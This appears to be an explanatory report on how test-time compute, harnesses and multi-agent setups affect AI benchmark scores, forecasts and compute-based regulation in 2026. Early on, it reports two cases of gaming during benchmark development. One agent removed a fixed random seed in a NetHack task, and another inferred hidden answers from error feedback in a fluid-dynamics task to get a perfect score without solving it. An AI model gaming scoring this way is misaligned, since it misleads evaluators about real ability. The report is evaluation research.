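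Scores on single tasks don't follow the smooth curve. In the gravitational-wave task, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score went from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps. The largest jump came between hours 4 and 5, when the judge's feedback showed that the estimated motion of the two black holes was the weakest part. The agent stopped reworking the whole analysis and calibrated the black holes' masses, which raised that part's score from 64 to 89.

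A best-so-far score can also rise through luck or by exploiting the scoring. While developing the benchmark, ByteDance saw an agent working on the dungeon game NetHack remove a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. In a fluid-dynamics task, another agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from the reported errors, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. ByteDance revised or dropped the affected tasks.

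### Learning or luck

To separate the effect of learning from that of repeated sampling, ByteDance tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two setups, each allowing 12 hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six attempts.

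Chance alone doesn't explain this 6.9-point gap, because the restarts had six opportunities to get lucky. Part of the gap may arise because every restart has to read the task and build a working first version again. The result is also specific to two-hour restarts. Over all 134 tasks, Opus gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so two separate six-hour attempts might have done better than six two-hour ones.

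Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found a case where restarting an agent works better than letting it continue. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on an EdgeBench task that involves classifying the nodes of a network. A single agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 12. If they are normally distributed, the better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so the better of two 6-hour runs should score around 59. Whether to continue or restart depends on how much an agent is still learning and how much its scores vary between runs.

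The benefit of continuing also depends on what information the agent keeps. ByteDance tested the Ralph loop, a harness that repeatedly starts a fresh session in the same workspace, with a progress file for the agent to read and update. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in one continuing session, which suggests that files and notes preserved most of what it needed.

A larger context window still helped Opus 4.8, even though it also had its files. On 42 tasks, the version with a million-token window scored 5.8 points higher than the one with a 200,000-token window after 2 hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12. The advantage shrank slightly over time, although a larger window would be expected to matter more as a run gets longer.

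### The claim that learning speed doubles every three months

ByteDance also compared models released at different times. It defined learning speed as the average gain in score over two hours, and measured it on 18 tasks where all the models' first attempts scored around 7 out of 100. Using tasks with similar starting scores reduces the influence of what the models already knew. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the following April. A trend line through the two leading models at each date gives a doubling time of roughly three months.

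Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so their gains did not come only from submitting more often. But the trend covers seven months and less than a seventh of the benchmark. The ratio also depends heavily on the early model's small gain. A rise from 3 points to 24 is eightfold, but it would be sixfold if the early model had gained 4 points. The doubling also has to stop, because an agent that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

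### Two thousand steps with a mouse and keyboard

EdgeBench leaves out tasks that depend mainly on seeing a screen. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, April 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks of this kind, each in a different program, including medical imaging and accounting software. The agent sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. A model scores each attempt against a checklist, and an attempt passes only if it completes every item.

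| Step limit for Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 6.5% |
| 500 | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% |

The number of tasks passed rises from 4 to 23. It barely changes between 50 and 100 steps, probably because most of the tasks can't be finished in 100 steps. Aggarwal and colleagues also removed a limit of $5 per attempt between the last two rows, so the higher step limit may not account for all of the gain there.

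Removing the cost limit helped GPT-5.4 much more, raising its pass rate from 3.0% to 27.5%. The limit had stopped it after at most 100 steps. Without the limit, it averaged 242 steps and about $18 per attempt. Gemini averaged 1,300 steps, over five times as many, and about $16 per attempt, but its pass rate was less than half of GPT-5.4's.

Gemini often repeated actions that had had no effect. In a larger set of its attempts, these repeats made up 78% of the steps in failed attempts and 39% in successful ones. It also often stopped too soon. When an additional model call reviewed the screenshots at the end and gave the agent feedback on what was missing, the pass rate rose to 14.0% under the same 2,000-step limit.

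Aggarwal and colleagues did not compare long attempts with repeated short ones. An average of 1,300 steps is enough for 26 attempts of 50 steps each. Attempts that short could not complete a task that needs 200 steps, but they might solve some of the shorter tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests whether an agent can explore an environment it knows nothing about. Each game shows the agent a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but doesn't state the rules or the goal. The agent has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use this on increasingly difficult levels. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition.

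The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), distinguishes actions for exploring from actions for carrying out a plan, but the score counts both. For each completed level it is

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a benchmark from people playing for the first time. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that takes 20 actions to work out the rules and 20 more to win, where a person needs 20 in all, scores 25%. Reasoning and tool calls that don't change the game are free.

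Each level's score is weighted by the level's number, so later levels count for more. In a three-level game, an agent that matches the human benchmark on the first two levels and takes twice as many actions on the third scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25)/6, or 62.5%. The official score is the average over games.

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual test of interaction. An agent can't work out the rules just by thinking before it acts, and every unnecessary action lowers its score, so the test mainly measures how much the agent learns from each action.

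### Agents that share what they find

Several agents can also explore at the same time and share what they discover. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 25 public games with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents had no manager or assigned roles and posted their findings to a shared log. The paper measured the share of games in which at least one agent completed every level, regardless of efficiency.

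| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working independently | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Communicating | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

Communicating teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but independent agents would have needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to match their results. The gain came from very few games, since teams of five completed only four of the 25. In one of those, 64 single attempts all failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of trials.

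On two games where communication had helped, Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the normal number of actions, as many as a whole team had. It never completed one game, which teams completed 15% of the time, and it completed the other at most 10% of the time, compared with 65% for teams. So for this model, giving one agent a much longer run worked less well than having several agents explore. When the five agents had to share one agent's normal allowance, each had too few actions to explore, and the team did worse than a single agent.

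A small example shows why communication can help. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs four and two. Working alone, both take six hours. If A shares its result after one hour and B continues from there, they finish after three. In general, k independent agents need the smallest of their total times, while a team needs the sum of the smallest times for each stage:

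T_independent = min_i Σ_j X_ij

T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij

where X_ij is the time agent i needs for stage j. The team can't be slower under these assumptions, but they require that agents can recognise real progress, pass it on without cost and keep searching in different directions.

Packing irregular pieces into a small rectangle meets these conditions fairly well, because a scorer grades every attempt. In three hours, the best of 20 teams of three agents scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. On the winning team, one agent proposed placing pieces where they touch the most neighbours, but its program was slow. A second agent wrote a fast version using only the first agent's message, and a third extended it to count contact with the walls.

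Independent agents did slightly better than communicating ones on Terminal-Bench, where the official check runs only after the agents finish. Two independent agents solved 62.4% of the 89 tasks, two communicating agents 60.7%, and a single agent 52.5%. The two pairs differ by less than two tasks, so this is evidence that communication didn't help, but not that it did harm. The independent pair also had an advantage because it was scored on the better of two results, while the communicating pair submitted only one. Independent agents were also ahead early in the ARC-AGI-3 runs, up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent.

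Larger teams run into another problem, because agents that copy each other's best solution stop exploring. Wang and colleagues therefore divided 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. That result was better than the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. It also won all four comparisons with a single team of 100. Their explanation uses a simple approximation for the best of N attempts with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

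expected best ≈ μ + σ · a_N

where a_N is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should reach about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should reach about 92. The teams lose some of the benefit of luck, but their higher average more than makes up for it. A single team of 100 gets only one draw. The formula predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks, and choosing the winner always required a reliable score.

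### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose fast in 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives early official results of 0.51% for the best model in March and 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. (Guanning Zeng's team built the Schema harness and is separate from the group that measured wasted tokens.) In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9% for the same model with OpenAI's own harness.

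The November results appear in two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* covers Anthropic's model.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Standard | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema, on the public games | 95.35% |
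| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Better models account for much of the rise. Scores with the standard harness rose from under 1% to between 70% and 79% in eight months, so Constantin's headline is overstated. Better memory may still explain some of the rise. OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July on missing settings, and ARC Prize says September's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

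The harness had a very large effect by itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and shortened its context as it filled up. On the public games, Sol scored 13.33% in the official comparison and 95.35% with the Schema harness. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the higher result. Developers can also study public games in advance. Neither point comes close to explaining the 82-point gap.

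Good system design can even make up for a much smaller compute budget. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with a score of 72.56% on the private games. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries had to run offline on one graphics chip within nine hours. The frontier models scored about the same with the standard harness, though on a different set of games.

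Longer interaction explains little of the rise, because the score penalises extra actions and an agent gets 100% only by completing the games about as efficiently as people do. The Schema harness gets more out of each action by having the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything it has observed, and plan inside the program before acting. The score doesn't count simulated moves, so the agent needs real ones only to discover or test a rule and to carry out its plan.

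## What compute budgets do to capability measurements and forecasts

On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness could multiply a model's score several times. The compute budget can have a similar effect. Evaluators usually stop an agent after a set number of tokens, steps or hours and count an unfinished task as a failure. If the agent would have succeeded with a larger budget, the score reflects the limit as well as the agent's ability.

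### Raising the limit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published several studies of this effect in 2026. In the first, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March), AISI allowed agents 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cybersecurity tasks. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models released since November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older models did.

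*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) extended the experiment to other fields. It tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) with the same simple harness, which summarised older text once the context passed 130,000 tokens so that an attempt could continue. Each model made ten attempts per task. In five of them the harness told the agent whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if the agent kept giving essentially the same one.

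| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

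AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, which are measured from the top of the usual range of budgets. Some evaluators already allow 7 or 16 million tokens, and most of the improvement comes below those budgets, so an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses it.

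The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. One possible reason is that an agent can run a program to see if it works but has no comparable way to test medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues also mention that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the grading model may not have distinguished good answers from better ones.

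An attempt counted as solved if any of its submissions was right, even if the agent had no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The curves therefore can't fall, and some of their rise comes from coverage, as in repeated sampling. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept a correct answer once they had one.

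McFadyen and colleagues also calculated the effect of splitting the full budget across ten shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On Terminal-Bench it rose from 66% to 72%, but below about 5 million total tokens, one long attempt did better because the short ones ended too early. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt even at the full budget. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, which is some evidence that they make better use of a long interaction.

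### Two hours or fourteen

Evaluators also express ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. A token limit lowers the estimated horizon because longer tasks tend to need more tokens. Suppose an agent can do tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours using 1, 4 and 16 million tokens respectively. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it fails the two longer tasks, so its horizon appears to be between one and four hours.

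On its narrow cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated the 80% horizon of the best current models at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

The budget also changed the apparent rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the larger budget. If every model's horizon had grown sevenfold, the trend line would have moved up without getting steeper.

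AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 6 and the faster one by about 17, so extending the trend for several years gives very different forecasts for the two budgets.

The 2-hour figure may be somewhat too low even for a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimated it by counting only successes that came within the first 2.5 million tokens. An agent that knew it had that limit might have done better, because it could skip optional checks or submit a partial solution early. Liu and colleagues found that search agents did better at a fixed limit when they could see how many calls they had left. If the 2-hour figure is too low, the gain from a larger budget looks bigger than it is.

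### Curves instead of single scores

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Noam Brown argues that results like these are a reason to stop reporting single scores. He proposes plotting performance against compute, and revising both benchmarks and the companies' preparedness frameworks (their rules for handling dangerous capabilities) to cover realistic high-compute use. If the curve is still rising at the highest compute tested, the evaluation has found only a lower bound on the model's capability.

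Safety evaluations can miss a dangerous capability if it appears only at a budget the evaluator didn't try. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could change a risk assessment. Results at low budgets matter too, because they show what someone with little money could do.

Actual use can go far beyond any of these test budgets. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese article about an interview with Brown, 许 describes how OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The agents ran for 88 hours and used about 130 billion tokens, 2,600 times AISI's limit of 50 million. A test of one agent would cover the average of 13 million tokens per agent, but it would miss what thousands of agents can do together. However, Brown attributed at most 10%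 of the success to the use of many agents and most of it to the underlying model.

Cost is the main practical objection to larger token budgets. An average attempt under the 50-million-token limit cost AISI around $10, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. One model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. If costs rose in proportion, the same 355 attempts with a billion tokens each would cost about $71,000. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, accepts that benchmark authors often can't afford this, and would like them to get much larger token allowances. On WeirdML, for example, agents spend a few dollars on machine-learning problems that would take a person several hours.

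Evaluators can use less compute by stopping once further tokens add little, or by predicting the rest of the curve, as ByteDance did fairly accurately on EdgeBench. Such a forecast works for an average over many tasks but is little help in predicting a rare success late in a run, which may be what matters most to a safety evaluator.

AISI's partner Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success instead. Suppose ten attempts succeed once at $2 per attempt, eight times at $10, and nine times at $40. The costs per success are $20, $12.50 and about $44. The middle budget is the best value, though a user who badly needs the ninth success may still pay for the largest.

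People also disagree about what to put on the horizontal axis:

| Axis | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Easy to count | A token from a large model costs more |
| Dollars | Allows comparison with a person's wages | Prices change, so old curves go out of date |
| Hours | Shows how soon a result is available | Many agents can work at once |
| Steps | Measures interaction | One step may contain 20 tokens or 20,000 |

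A token limit is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it covers only output tokens or all tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. An agent that rereads its context at every step can use many times more total tokens than it writes. Joelbkr prefers to measure the full cost in dollars, because someone deciding whether to use an agent or hire a person has to compare costs.

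### More tokens per task, or longer tasks

Agents use far more tokens per task than they did in 2024, and Ord had warned that progress achieved this way becomes too expensive. In February 2026, Greenblatt objected in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that token counts rise for two different reasons. Models use more tokens on a task of a given size, and they take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Greenblatt therefore divides the agent's cost by what a person would charge for the same task, and calls a gain inference scaling only when that ratio rises.

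Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and each new generation of models can complete tasks eight times as long. In one scenario, the agent always costs 5% as much as the person. In the other, the agent's cost as a percentage of the person's grows tenfold with each generation.

| Generation | Task length | Human cost | Agent at a constant 5% | Agent with a rising share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | $5 (5%) |
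| 2 | 8 hours | $800 | $40 | $400 (50%) |
| 3 | 64 hours | $6,400 | $320 | $32,000 (500%) |

Both columns show the same growth in time horizon and a steep rise in cost per task. In the first case, the agent still costs a twentieth as much as a person, so cost is no reason to expect the trend to stop. In the second, hardly anyone would use the third generation for 64-hour tasks until its cost fell at least fivefold. A forecaster who looks only at the horizon can't distinguish the two cases.

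Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but illustrated the argument with invented data. Ord replied with real cost curves based on METR's tests. At low budgets, some models did even better than Greenblatt had assumed, with the horizon growing as about the fifth power of spending, so doubling the spending made the horizon about 32 times as long. But the curves for several OpenAI models crossed, so a newer model was cheaper than an older one at some horizons and more expensive at others. Ord also noticed that the most cost-effective point on each curve was getting more expensive, even per hour of human work.

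Greenblatt answered that these curves come from cutting agents off early, so they don't show the best result each amount of money could buy. An agent that completes part of the task only near the end of its budget looks useless at any smaller budget. Ord accepted this, so the exchange clarified what to measure, but it didn't settle which trend dominated in 2025.

In AISI's results, the larger token budget went partly to longer tasks and partly to more tokens for the same amount of work. The budget rose 20-fold while the horizon rose 7-fold, so the token allowance per hour of human work rose about 2.9-fold (20/7). The comparison uses one generation of models at two budgets, so it doesn't show how token use changes between generations.

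AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. It fitted a power law in human working time with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which means a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. That fits Greenblatt's account well. But AISI also says an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and week-long work takes billions, a much steeper rise. A 40-hour week is only 40 times as long as an hour, so an exponent of 1 would give tens or hundreds of millions. These figures don't establish the exact relation, which matters a great deal for the cost of long tasks.

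### Trading training for inference

A developer can sometimes reach the same score with a model trained with less compute by letting it use more tokens. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026) estimates from public benchmark results that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute to reach the same score. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated a factor between 10 and 100.

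The figure of 25 is less precise than it looks. It comes from the number of tokens that two groups of models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond: about 111,300 for the group with more training and 1.6 million for the group with a tenth as much. Those counts differ by a factor of 14, or 10^1.2. They also measure tokens rather than FLOPs, so if the less-trained models had a third as many parameters, each token would take a third of the compute and the factor would fall to about 5.

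The rate at which extra inference substitutes for training also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more. On harder benchmarks, extra inference was generally a poorer substitute for training.

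Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every release period, though scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods. The gain from a given increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. The curves join the best models in each range of token use, so the models at one end often differ from those at the other. They also include no repeated sampling. The curves are therefore good evidence that newer models can use more tokens, but weaker evidence about where any one model stops improving.

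Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer saves $90 million by training a smaller model, but each answer costs 25 cents instead of 1 cent. The extra 24 cents per answer would use up the saving after 375 million answers. A company with a popular product would soon spend more than it saved, while a group that only wants a few thousand very good answers would keep nearly all of the saving.

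Falling prices make a large inference budget affordable sooner. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which would offset a 25-fold increase in cost in 1.4 to 2 years. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate for a broad index of benchmarks is a factor of 73 each year. That estimate is very uncertain, because the weighted average is 27 or 32,000 depending on whether it includes one group of results. Better-trained models get cheaper too, so falling prices don't remove their advantage.

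*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores has depended on more expensive models. Last year's best score may therefore be cheap to match today, while this year's best may cost more than last year's did when it was new.

### Rules based on training compute

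Some proposals for regulating AI use training compute as a sign of how capable a model may be. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and post-training, the stage that includes RL, above 10²³ FLOPs. Runs above 10²² FLOPs would need approval and oversight.

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that training-compute thresholds become less useful as inference contributes more to performance. One fear is that a permitted model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs could use more inference to match one trained with 10²⁷. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, closing that 1,000-fold gap would take 10^(3 × 1.4), or about 16,000, times as much inference per answer. If performance levels off first, no amount of inference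 would close it. For this reason, Ruiloba Portilla thinks that training thresholds remain useful, but that regulators should set them low enough to allow for what inference adds.

A developer could also use inference to improve the model. A model with a large token budget writes good solutions, and the developer trains another model of similar size to produce them with fewer tokens. Repeating this might raise ability without more pretraining compute. A threshold could still cover the resulting model if it counted the compute used to write the training data. Ruiloba Portilla considers this the more serious problem because cheap inference makes the process easier, although public data don't show whether developers do it repeatedly.

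The counting method can decide whether a run is legal. By the earlier estimate of 0.5% of pretraining arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, well below the proposed limit for post-training. By its share of chip time, 3.75%, it would count as 1.2 × 10²³, slightly above the limit. (DeepSeek's base model, at about 3 × 10²⁴, would already have broken the limit on training runs.)

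In November 2026, OpenAI suggested another measure, which would track models by how well they predict text after pretraining (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This measures the result of pretraining instead of the compute used, so it would register improvements from better algorithms but not from RL or test-time compute. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to figures from the company's reply (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more RL.

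Regulators can therefore use a training-compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but not to determine what a model can do. For that, they need to test it at several inference budgets, including ones as large as a determined user could afford.

### When reinforcement learning catches up

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the rapid growth of RL compute would soon end. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. If such jumps continued, RL would use as much compute as the largest complete training runs within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four. Progress in reasoning might slow as well.

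Epoch AI's initial estimate of RL compute was probably too high. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL had generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 20% as much compute as pretraining. Details DeepSeek published later suggest much less. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would total only about 350 billion tokens if every one had reached the maximum length. If o1 also used less RL compute than Epoch AI thought, RL compute had more room to grow before it matched pretraining compute.

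The coding company Cursor reported that it used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The largest developers have not published comparable figures. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL produced 18 months of gains. This fits the rapid growth that Epoch AI described, but doesn't show whether or when that growth ended at OpenAI.

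Total compute has grown at about the expected rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that, as of November 2026, spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. New computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If RL now takes a large share of training compute, RL compute can't keep growing tenfold every few months. The results covered here don't yet show a slowdown in capability growth. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, were still rising in November.

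### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what slower growth in all research compute would do to METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They let the horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, so better algorithms work like extra compute:

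Y = F(A · C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much experiments contribute, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find faster. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experiments keep a constant share of total research compute, the growth rate of the horizon becomes

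g_horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_compute

where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute. Past data show steady growth in both quantities, so Whitfill and colleagues treat the whole factor in front of g_compute as a constant. If compute then grows half as fast, the horizon does too, and its doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

The delay is longer for more distant milestones. A milestone four doublings beyond the slowdown takes 56 months to reach instead of 28, and one eight doublings beyond takes 112 instead of 56. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the 50% horizon reaches one month of human work in 2033 instead of 2029. The 80% horizon starts shorter, so it has further to go after the slowdown and reaches one month seven years later than it would under the simple trend.

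Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. Horizon rose with compute in both families, following similar trends with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this result decisive. The theory's strongest assumption is that experiments limit algorithmic progress and researchers' labour does not. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research without more compute. If such a loop exists, the forecast delays are too long.

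The model also leaves out inference compute, although time horizons depend on it. If AISI's result held for METR's tasks, a budget 20 times as large would lengthen the horizon sevenfold. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the old rate. But this would be a one-time gain, and another 20 months' worth would require at least another 20-fold increase in the budget.

### Why progress might continue anyway

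Tillman argues that the most impressive AI results arrive sooner when models keep improving with more compute per task than they used in training. A developer can then reach a new level of performance by running an existing model for longer, without first training it on tasks that use that much compute. These gains also make dangerous-capability tests harder, since testers can't assume that a model stops improving at its per-task training budget. They help forecasts only as far as they continue, and Tillman expects the rate of improvement to fall as models go further beyond that budget.

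Cheaper inference would allow more such runs. In its November listing, Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, because running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips. If the number of tasks stayed constant, that growth rate would allow 20 times as many tokens per task after about two years. Rising demand is likely to use much of the added capacity, and a slowdown in chip purchases would slow both this growth and training.

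Once a frontier model has achieved a result, distillation makes it available to more users. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI gives the example of an AI system that can copy a complicated piece of web software for $50,000. At the fastest rate it considers likely, the price would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. This weakens the claim that high inference costs will keep useful abilities out of reach for long. It has less bearing on the delays that Whitfill and colleagues derive, because those delays concern when any model first reaches a given horizon, and a distilled model can only follow one that already has.
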